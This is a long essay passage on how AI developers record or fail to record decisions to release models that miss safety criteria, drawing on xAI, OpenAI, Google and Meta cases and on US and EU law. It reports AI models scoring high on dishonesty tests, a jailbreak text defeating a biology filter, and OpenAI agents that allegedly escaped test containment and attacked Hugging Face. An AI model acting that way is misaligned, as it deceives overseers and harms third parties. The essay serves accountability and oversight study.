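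*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, which would be a reason to change the criterion. If xAI agreed, it could have replaced the test or exempted coding models. But xAI (2025) kept the same limit, without an exemption, in the framework it wrote in December to comply with California's SB 53.

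Whether a model meets a criterion can depend on how the criterion is worded, as another Grok release shows. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports dishonesty rates of 49% for the version that reasons before answering and 46% for the version that doesn't. Both pass if the 50% limit applies to the measured rate. If the 49% comes from all 1,000 questions, its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 52%, so the reasoning version would fail a rule that required the whole interval to be below 50%. xAI had not specified which rule it used.

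In the same card, xAI also disclosed that it had used only the English requests from its multilingual set of harmful requests for results in earlier cards, a mistake it noticed while testing Grok 4.1. This is the clearest oversight in any of these cases, because xAI described the error and how it found it. It did not give corrected scores for the older models, so readers can't tell whether the error had hidden a problem.

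Across all languages, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests, the same rate as in the hypothetical release. That doesn't count as a missed criterion because xAI's limit of 1 in 20 covers a separate set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter for those questions missed 3% of the ones on biology, and 20%, four times the limit, when testers added text designed to trick it. The model might still have refused many of the questions the filter missed, and the framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies to attacks. To know whether Grok 4.1 passed, a reader would need the rate at which it answered restricted questions with the filter on, both with and without attacks.

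In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, without describing the changes. It reported no score for the multi-agent version, explaining that the test would have interfered with the agents' instructions. This record is better than the one for Grok Code Fast 1 in one respect, because xAI disclosed the omission and its reason at the time. But the December framework still required a score below 50%. xAI may have thought the single-agent result covered both versions, or it may have knowingly released the multi-agent version without the required evidence.

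xAI then seems to have dropped the limit. The loss-of-control section of the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June refers to "a set of benchmarks" but gives no maximum dishonesty rate. Anyone who compared Grok Code Fast 1 with that section alone would find no numerical limit that the model missed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a rule

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For models that OpenAI's staff use heavily, a High rating can require safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The dispute is over whether a High rating in cybersecurity alone triggers that requirement.

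OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states in its introduction that the rating activated "the associated safeguards". Near the end, OpenAI acknowledges that it monitored internal use only after the model had acted. This could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI shows that its protections are adequate. In a note, OpenAI explains that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy.

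The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by skipping safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The Midas Project argued that even if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

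OpenAI reinterpreted a criterion here, but it did so more openly than the hypothetical policy team that limited a criterion to English. It published its reading on the day of the release and admitted that the text could mean something else. However, it said only that it had noticed the ambiguity "recently", which leaves the timing unclear. The note was a clarification if OpenAI noticed the ambiguity before it knew how the model would be rated, but if it noticed only after the High rating, the new reading spared it from delaying the model or granting an exception. A drafting note from 2025 showing that OpenAI had always meant the narrower rule would count strongly in its favour.

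Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes. After the release, a spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. The system card's section on internal use does not mention the group.

The evidence in the card is mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers watched the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's conclusion may have been right, but it was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability.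 For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model was capable enough, even though it had no good way to test this.

Companies have a reason to reach the more convenient conclusion. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, and nothing public shows that OpenAI did. But the pressure makes it more important to record what evidence would have changed the decision.

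The complaint appears to have produced no public finding. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The larger dispute also remains. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in a later version of the framework, but that version would not show what the earlier wording required in February.

### Google's Deep Think update

A week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, Deep Think scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

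The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When The Midas Project asked again, Google added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a separate model card, seven days after the Deep Think update. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

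If so, Google's first answer resembles the stale dashboard, with an old model's results used in place of a new one's. But Google may have tested the new model before launch without publishing the results, in which case the model might have met its criterion. The spokesperson may also have been misinformed even if the people who approved the launch were not. This account comes from a critic of the company and omits the dates of the additional tests, so it isn't enough to classify the case with confidence.

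### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved internal testing rather than a public release, but OpenAI's safety rules also cover some internal use. California announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in November.

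The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant supervision. The state alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it puts on public models, and that it knew the models were dangerous. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it days later.

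If these allegations are true, the case combines an accepted risk with a possible oversight. Removing safeguards is a normal way to measure what a model can do, and xAI calls it "standard practice" in the card for Grok Code Fast 1. OpenAI would have accepted that risk while relying on a closed testing environment to contain the model, but it could have done so without knowing that the containment was flawed. The unauthorised traffic that engineers saw in May but did not understand suggests that the failed containment was an oversight, unless someone did understand it and let the tests continue. No court has yet decided whether it was an oversight.

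A separate dispute concerns when OpenAI should have stopped development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 25 July that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this and said it was conducting a review. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the framework, but noted that the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough.

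OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but the public documents don't show when it first compared the July attack with the definition of that level. The date matters because a company can delay a duty to halt development by delaying the assessment that would trigger it. Nothing public shows that OpenAI did this. A dated entry reading "assessed against Critical on 22 July; evidence insufficient because no severe flaw was involved" would have shown that OpenAI had considered the question and why it continued development.

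Johnston also pointed out that the models had reportedly worked independently for days. In February, OpenAI had interpreted its framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards for models with both a High rating and that kind of autonomy. In September, the Midas Project also complained about Astra. It claimed that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If so, OpenAI may have skipped the assessments, or completed them and kept them private.

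### What one more line would have settled

Most of these cases would be much easier to classify if the company had added one line to its records at the time. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI could have written a note like this one, in which the approver and date are invented: "Exceeds the 50% limit on MASK. The chief executive approved an exception for coding use on 25 August." The note would have shown when the decision was made and that the decision-maker knew both the score and the rule.

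| Case | Did the company give a reason at the time? | Classification | The extra line needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late evaluations | None published | Unclear | Who extended the deadline, and when |
| Anthropic's changed tasks | None published | Deliberate change; the breach may have been an oversight | Whether staff checked if the policy needed amending |
| Anthropic's missing techniques | An internal report disclosed the gap | Probably a lapse, perhaps accepted later | When executives read the report |
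| Anthropic's scaling buffer | None published | Probably a choice | The date of the decision to use rough predictions |
| GPT-4o update | Not published until a week later | Between acceptance and oversight; no criterion | The testers' own words |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes, but without mentioning the limit | Probably an acceptance; authority unknown | Who approved an exception to the limit |
| Grok's English-only tests | Not applicable | Oversight | Corrected scores for the earlier models |
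| Grok 4.20 with several agents | Yes, for leaving out the test | Knowing omission; authority unknown | Whether the single-agent score was meant to count |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Criterion reinterpreted | When OpenAI noticed the ambiguity |
| Deep Think update | None published | Unclear | The model version and date of each safety test |
| Hugging Face attack | Not publicly established | Alleged acceptance of weaker safeguards; containment failure disputed | What engineers thought the traffic in May was |

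## Who is answerable when an acceptance was never written

Courts and regulators often have to assign fault without a written acceptance. Their decision can depend on what people knew, because most legal systems treat someone who knowingly takes a risk more harshly than someone who fails to notice it.

### Degrees of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, grades fault by what a person knew and wanted. Civil courts use similar grades but often define them more loosely. The table applies these grades to the first hypothetical release, in which a model gave 7 dangerous answers per 100 against a limit of 5.

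| Degree of fault | What the person did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nobody checked which model the dashboard's result came from |
| Recklessness | Knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | The head of safety read the result, had no good reason to trust account screening, and approved the launch |
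| Wilful blindness | Thought a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it | The team lead asked colleagues not to open the report |
| Intention | Wanted the harm, or knew it was practically certain | An executive launched the model to help someone build a weapon |

Releasing a system that is known to miss a safety criterion isn't always reckless. If the head of safety had good evidence that screening would stop dangerous users, the risk may have been justified, and the head of safety may not be to blame for approving it.

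Courts often treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer. It had bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to look for patents but did not mention the copying. The court held that a jury could find wilful blindness from this conduct, although nobody at the company had written that they thought the fryer was patented.

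An unwritten acceptance can pass for negligence because the two differ in what someone was thinking, which whoever brings the case usually has to prove. If the head of safety approved the launch by phone and later denies having seen the report, the company's file looks the same as a careless company's. Suppose a regulator would fine a company €10 million for a knowing breach and €2 million for a negligent one. A company that writes down its decision can expect the larger fine. If it writes nothing, and the regulator can prove knowledge in one such case out of five, the average fine is €3.6 million.

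Delaware law, which governs many large US companies because they are incorporated there, lets a company exempt its directors from paying it damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for bad faith.

Courts can also treat a company as knowing something that no single employee knows. US courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job, but in the hypothetical company a tester might know only the result and the policy team only the limit. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England after the trial judge had told jurors to add together what its employees knew. Other courts have refused to do this in fraud cases, where they look for one person with a guilty state of mind. Combining employees' knowledge may be a fair way to make a company pay, but it can't show that anyone accepted the risk.

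### Messages, timing and testimony

Suppose an access log shows that the head of safety opened the test report at 4.10 pm. At 4.25 they wrote to the launch manager, "Call me about the chemistry numbers", and at 5 pm the manager scheduled the launch. No message records a decision, but a court could reasonably infer one. It could also question both people under oath about the call. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about prison officials, the US Supreme Court said that a court may infer that someone knew of a risk because the risk was obvious, though the person can still show that they were unaware of it.

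The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is seeking documents and testimony from AI companies. According to CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency demanded documents, reportedly including some on safety incidents and safeguards. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The testimony could cover decisions that nobody wrote down, although memories may have faded and witnesses may have reasons to protect themselves.

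Sometimes the only evidence of a leader's decision is other people's messages. In January 2026, internal Meta documents became public in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who alleges that the company failed to stop sexual material and propositions from reaching children on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that, according to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned could have sexual interactions.

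Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. According to an internal summary from February 2024, he thought AI companions should be less restricted than safety staff wanted. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that one unnamed employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that leaders of the generative AI group had resisted. It also reports that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors.

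If the summary is accurate, Zuckerberg took part in the decision, but the summary doesn't show which warnings he had received. Some of the warnings were about a different problem. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected in writing to offering adults romantic AI characters that represented minors. An executive could know about that objection without knowing what the companions might say to a 14-year-old. An investigator would have to match each warning to the decision it concerned and find out whether it arrived in time to affect that decision.

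Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by The Western Journal, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". Any case built from other people's messages is open to this objection, because the side that selects them can leave out those that give a different impression. A dated note from Zuckerberg, giving his decision and reasons, would have been better evidence for either side.

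### Board minutes that don't mention safety

Shareholders can sue a Delaware company's directors for failing to supervise it. In these cases, a gap in the minutes can count against the directors.

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died in the 2015 outbreak. According to the shareholder's complaint, Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board met on 29 January 2014, five days after samples from the company's Oklahoma plant tested positive for a second time, but the minutes contain no discussion of listeria. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in the case, Strine (2019) found only one reference to food sanitation in that year's minutes, a report that an outside audit "went well".

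The board allegedly had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass on safety reports. The court held that these allegations supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to set up a monitoring system. Delaware law treats that as bad faith, so an exemption from liability for carelessness wouldn't protect them.

The ruling didn't find the directors liable, because it came before any trial, when the court had to draw all fair inferences in the shareholder's favour. The court inferred only that the directors had set up no system for hearing about problems like the listeria, not that they had known about it and accepted the risk. In the terms used here, the board's failure was a very serious oversight, while the managers allegedly knew about the listeria.

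The Delaware Court of Chancery went further in the 2021 Boeing case, which followed two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that, on the facts alleged, Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. Zurn also inferred that the directors knew they were falling short, partly because Boeing's lead director had publicly described safety discussions that the board's records did not support. This, too, was a ruling on the complaint, not a verdict. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, paid by their insurers, without admitting wrongdoing.

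Good records can help directors for the same reason. In a later lawsuit over Boeing's production plans, a court rejected the claim that the company had consciously avoided its legal duties for profit, because the records showed that managers had made informed assessments of the risks. But Erpenbach cautions in *Board Oversight of AI* that a clean process is evidence of diligence, "not a substitute for it". A supplier's routine update can change what an AI system does after directors approve it, so even a perfect record of the approval may no longer describe the system in use.

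### What shareholders can see when minutes are missing

Shareholders usually get the minutes by using their right to inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's company law. Blank Rome's *Delaware 'Books and Records' Law Is Keeping up with Tech* describes the earlier rule, which let them see emails and text messages where these were necessary for a proper purpose. Since March 2025, they have normally been limited to a list of formal records, including board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with the board's actions. To get emails and texts, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2025).

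Under an exception in the 2025 law, the court may order a company that has no minutes to hand over their "functional equivalent", but only as far as this is necessary and essential to the shareholder's purpose. In *Moran v. UNATION, Inc*, a magistrate's report, Wright (2025) interpreted the phrase to cover a document if, alone or with others, it conveys substantially the same information as the missing minutes would have and a reasonable reader could draw substantially the same conclusions from it.

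Unation, an events company, refused its former chief executive's demand for records and then failed to defend the lawsuit. The magistrate inferred that some board records probably didn't exist, since the company had withheld them even from its own chief executive, and ordered it to produce equivalents. Without such an order, a company could limit what it had to disclose by ignoring the lawsuit. Because Unation never contested the facts, the report is little guide to how a court would treat a company that argued its minutes were complete.

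Wright explains that the court can't order equivalents under this exception if the minutes exist. Suppose the hypothetical company's directors discussed the 7 in 100 before launch. If nobody took minutes, a shareholder might obtain the emails in which directors described the discussion, but if the minutes read "The board discussed the launch", the shareholder would have to meet the much harder test for emails. A shareholder could therefore learn less when minutes are thin than when they are missing, although thin minutes might also support the inference in *Marchand* that the board had ignored safety. Neither route would easily give the shareholder evidence of the head of safety's phone call, because it wasn't a board meeting.

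*Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) predicts that the new limits will favour companies with thorough and consistent board records. The limits look fairly secure for now. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (Debevoise, 2026) reports that the court upheld two other sections of the same act, in a challenge that did not target the inspection rules.

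### Lost and withheld evidence

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party to a US federal lawsuit loses electronic records that it had a duty to keep because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable. The party must have failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records, and they must be impossible to restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to keep them from being used in the lawsuit, and even severe carelessness doesn't meet that test.

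Google faced this rule when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued it over its app store. Google had left many employees to decide whether to save work chats that would otherwise disappear after 24 hours. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that the company had failed to preserve these chats, and later told jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case.

The same could happen to the hypothetical company if its head of safety had approved the launch in a disappearing chat after an incident had made a lawsuit likely. But the rule covers only records that once existed, so someone who wanted to leave no trace would do better to make an unrecorded phone call than to delete a message. The rule also usually wouldn't cover a chat that disappeared a year before anyone expected a lawsuit.

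The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, puts more pressure on companies to disclose what they have. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Once a person seeking compensation has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect the company's trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company may rebut that presumption.

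The presumption also applies if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Some duties under the AI Act could count as such requirements. The claimant must still show the damage and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property not used exclusively for work. Someone who lost a job opportunity because of biased hiring software would usually have no claim under it.

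If the hypothetical company withheld its test report from an injured person, the court could presume that the model was defective, but not that the head of safety had read the report. The unrecorded phone call probably isn't evidence at the company's disposal, so failing to produce it would not lead to any presumption. But the injured person doesn't need to prove who knew, because the directive makes companies liable without fault. The company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would hardly help a company whose own testers had found the problem, even if nobody else had opened their report. Whether the company accepted the miss or overlooked it therefore makes little difference to this person's compensation.

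### Whether silence should count as acceptance

Even after all this, a court may be unable to establish who decided. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. In the hypothetical launch, the tester, the product manager, the engineer who built the dashboard and the head of safety may all have contributed, and each could blame the others.

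Thompson argued for judging people individually, by what they did or failed to do and whether they had a good excuse. Ignorance is an excuse only if the person wasn't at fault for being ignorant. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have controlled little of what happened, and "taking responsibility" can become a ritual that has no consequences for the leader. Thompson also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that leaves no individual to answer for anything.

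This helps with a leader who left an acceptance unwritten, but only once someone has shown what the leader knew. A default rule could settle the cases where nobody can show that. When a company releases a system that missed a criterion and has no decision record, the rule would treat the accepting authority as having accepted the risk, unless that person shows that they didn't know and had taken reasonable steps to find out.

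The main argument for this rule is that the accepting authority can prevent the uncertainty with a few minutes' work, while an investigator may spend months trying to resolve it and fail. The rule would also stop companies from benefiting when they leave an acceptance unwritten. In the earlier example, a company that wrote nothing faced an average fine of €3.6 million instead of €10 million. Under the default rule, it would face the larger fine with or without a written record unless it could rebut the presumption, and a record might at least show that it had good reasons.

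US law holds some executives responsible without proof that they knew of the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain whose warehouse was infested with rodents. Prosecutors needed to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent it would have had a defence. The fine was $250, and convicting someone without proof of knowledge is easier to justify when the punishment is that small.

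One objection is that the rule would punish people who didn't know about the risk. Proving ignorance is hard, particularly for someone who has left the company and lost access to its files. The rule could also make the record it was meant to improve less accurate, because an oversight would be recorded as "risk accepted", and the company might replace a manager instead of fixing a faulty dashboard.

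People would also adapt to the rule. Junior staff might copy the head of safety on everything so that nobody could accuse them of keeping quiet, and the head of safety might sign long forms without reading them. Lawyers might still advise against written reasons because of how juries react to a company that has weighed risks on paper.

Suppose the hypothetical company had adopted the rule before launching its model with a result of 7 in 100, and its log contained no entry for the launch. If the head of safety had approved the launch by phone and later denied knowing about the result, the rule would work well, because the investigator wouldn't need to prove what the head of safety said on the call. The head of safety would have to explain why they didn't know about a missed criterion they were responsible for checking, and an access log showing that they had opened the report would settle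 whether they knew.

If the dashboard had shown the old model's 4 in 100, a fair outcome would depend on which records the company had kept. The head of safety could rebut the presumption with a saved copy of the dashboard and a log showing that they had never opened the new report. They might still be negligent for trusting a dashboard that didn't identify the model, but they would not have accepted the risk. If the dashboard kept no history, an innocent person might have no way to prove their innocence. The company should therefore save this evidence automatically, and its failure to do so shouldn't count against the head of safety.

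Too much documentation would cause a different failure. Suppose the tester had sent the head of safety 300 reports that month, with the 7 in 100 result on page 40 of one of them. If receiving a report counted as knowing its contents, the rule would have encouraged the tester to send so many reports that the result was hard to find, and the head of safety would have been blamed for missing it. A better rule would count only a short notice that named the criterion, the limit and the result, so the head of safety would have one message to answer.

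With these changes, the rule seems worth adopting inside companies, where the penalty might be losing a bonus or the authority to approve launches. A regulator could also apply it to the company, which can afford to keep logs and insure itself. It would be a poor basis for convicting an individual of a crime that requires knowledge, and using it that way would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because jurors might have thought they had to presume intent.

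The log should record who is answerable separately from what is known about the decision. For a launch that nobody could explain, an accurate entry would be "No record of a decision; head of safety answerable under the default rule; knowledge not established." Writing "Risk accepted by head of safety" would imply that this person knew about the risk, when the rule only establishes that they must answer for the launch.

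## Whether written acceptances discourage candour

A company that keeps an honest log also creates evidence that can be used against it. In the entry proposed earlier for a missed jailbreak limit, the chief safety officer acknowledges the failure, a commercial motive and a colleague's objection. If a jailbreak later helps someone commit a serious crime, a victim's lawyer could read those lines to a jury and need little other testimony.

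The company's lawyers can foresee this, and might advise the officer to write "risks reviewed, safeguards adequate", to settle the matter by phone, or to order a smaller test that is less likely to find a problem. Staff might also stop sending each other candid messages. A duty to record acceptances could then leave investigators with less information than they have today, and the company with less knowledge of its own models.

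### What mock jurors made of a risk analysis

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that juries punish companies for having studied a risk, even when the study is sound. His *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) describes the experiment reported in that article and a follow-up.

In the first experiment, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that could have changed a car's electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a car. The change would have prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. In every version, the company had decided against the change, and courts had already awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The versions differed only in their account of how the company had decided. Participants chose whether to add punitive damages and how much. These damages punish a defendant instead of compensating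 anyone. The follow-up, with 206 people, added the last two versions in the table.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the courts' figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
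| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's method did worst. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million as a figure they had to exceed to get the company's attention. But when the company explained why it made such studies, the median award was no higher than when it had made none. Good reasons may therefore offset much of the harm a record does to its author.

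The experiment tests only part of the objection. The company in the first row had some idea of the risk, so its decision was closer to a vague acceptance than to an oversight. The analyses also put a price on human life, and jurors may have resented that more than the knowledge of the risk. An entry about a jailbreak filter need not include such a price.

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the results but questioned Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. MacCoun pointed out that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight bias can't easily explain why the awards differed. Many people may simply think it wrong to trade lives for money. MacCoun added that such simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials, where jurors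 deliberate.

The follow-up was Viscusi's own work, so it isn't an independent replication. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, later accused a book on punitive damages that Viscusi co-wrote of "error and overreaching". Better instructions from judges wouldn't necessarily help companies either, since Viscusi (2002) found mock jurors unwilling or unable to follow a set of model instructions.

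### The Pinto memo

The most famous document of this kind concerns the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire after another vehicle hit it from behind. The driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was seriously injured. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later cut to $3.5 million.

A Ford memo compared the $137.5 million cost of a safer fuel system with $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each burn death at $200,000. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because this kind of analysis "said it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner".

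The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular account in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Drawing on Schwartz, Viscusi explains that Ford wrote the memo because the road-safety regulator was considering a new rule, and that the memo dealt with fires after a car rolls over. Grimshaw's car had been hit from behind. The arithmetic also suggests that the memo was not specifically about the Pinto, because $137.5 million at $11 a vehicle would have paid for 12.5 million vehicles, about six times the number of Pintos on the road.

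The Ford memo damaged the company partly because people mistook it for a record of a decision it didn't concern. An entry that identified its criterion, product and date would be harder to misread, but this would do little to help a company that really had made the trade-off people accused Ford of making.

Viscusi thinks cases like this taught carmakers to stop writing things down. General Motors gave its staff a list of words to avoid in reports, including "defect", "serious" and "safety". In 2014 it recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it blamed for 13 deaths. The 315-page investigation that the company commissioned mentioned no study of the switch's safety. Viscusi admits that nobody knows whether lawsuits caused this. Managers who didn't want to pay for repairs would have had their own reasons to discourage discussion of safety.

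### How lawyers shape safety documents

Cybersecurity provides more direct evidence. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators whom companies hire after a cyberattack. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

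Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One feared that a report would list nine improvements, the client would make only three, and a later attack would exploit one of the other six. A release record's list of rejected options carries the same risk. The lawyers were also more likely to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the companies with the most to learn were less likely to get one. Investigators said the lack of written reports made it harder for technical staff to check their progress or to persuade managers to pay for improvements.

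These interviews concern attacks that had already happened, when a lawsuit may be close, so they don't show how lawyers treat a launch decision. Anthropic's published review of its own compliance shows that a company can voluntarily disclose minor failings, but not whether it would disclose a serious one.

Lawyers can also influence research before anyone writes it up. In her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia considered four sets of messages between Meta researchers. The messages recounted lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" research on harm to teenagers. Meta was already facing lawsuits on the subject at the time, and it did not dispute the messages' accuracy. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm,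 judge rules*, the company replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

Williams found probable cause, though not proof, that Meta had used the advice to further a crime, fraud or other misconduct, and ordered it to hand over the messages. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) defended such advice as routine. Lawyers often warn staff, for example, not to present one employee's speculation as the company's view. The brief also noted that two California courts had kept the same messages confidential, one of them because the research survived in versions from both before and after the advice. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) separately reported the federal ruling in California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported that the District of Columbia's appeal court refused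 in July to overturn Williams's order, finding no "clear and indisputable error".

### Protecting what people write

Attorney–client privilege, the rule at issue in Meta's case, keeps confidential requests for legal advice and the answers to them out of court. A company might try to use it by having a lawyer commission each release record. But Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, a law firm's guide, describes US courts refusing to protect reports on cyberattacks when their main purpose wasn't clearly legal. In one case, the company had shared the report widely and used it in its operations. A release record's protection gets weaker as the record becomes more useful to staff, and the launch it documents is a business decision rather than a legal one. When privilege holds, it keeps the record from investigators who need it.

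Confidential filing would put a dated copy outside the company without showing it to a jury. Viscusi suggests that carmakers could file their risk analyses with the US Department of Transportation, which would review and approve them. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect the material that investigators produce after a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but require companies to disclose specific evidence about what happened. California's confidential summaries and the EU's Model Reports already partly work this way. But the AI Office that receives a Model Report can also seek to punish the company that wrote it, so the company still has a reason to be vague.

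Aviation gives the two roles to different agencies. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others and removed the names, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, subject to several conditions. People have filed well over a million reports, which suggests that protection can encourage people to disclose problems. But the total doesn't show how many reports they would have filed anyway or how many accidents the programme has prevented.

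One of the conditions is that the violation was inadvertent, so the protection excludes deliberate acceptances. This limits what AI companies could borrow. Under a similar rule, the engineer who built the stale dashboard could report it safely, but the head of safety who knowingly approved a launch would not be protected.

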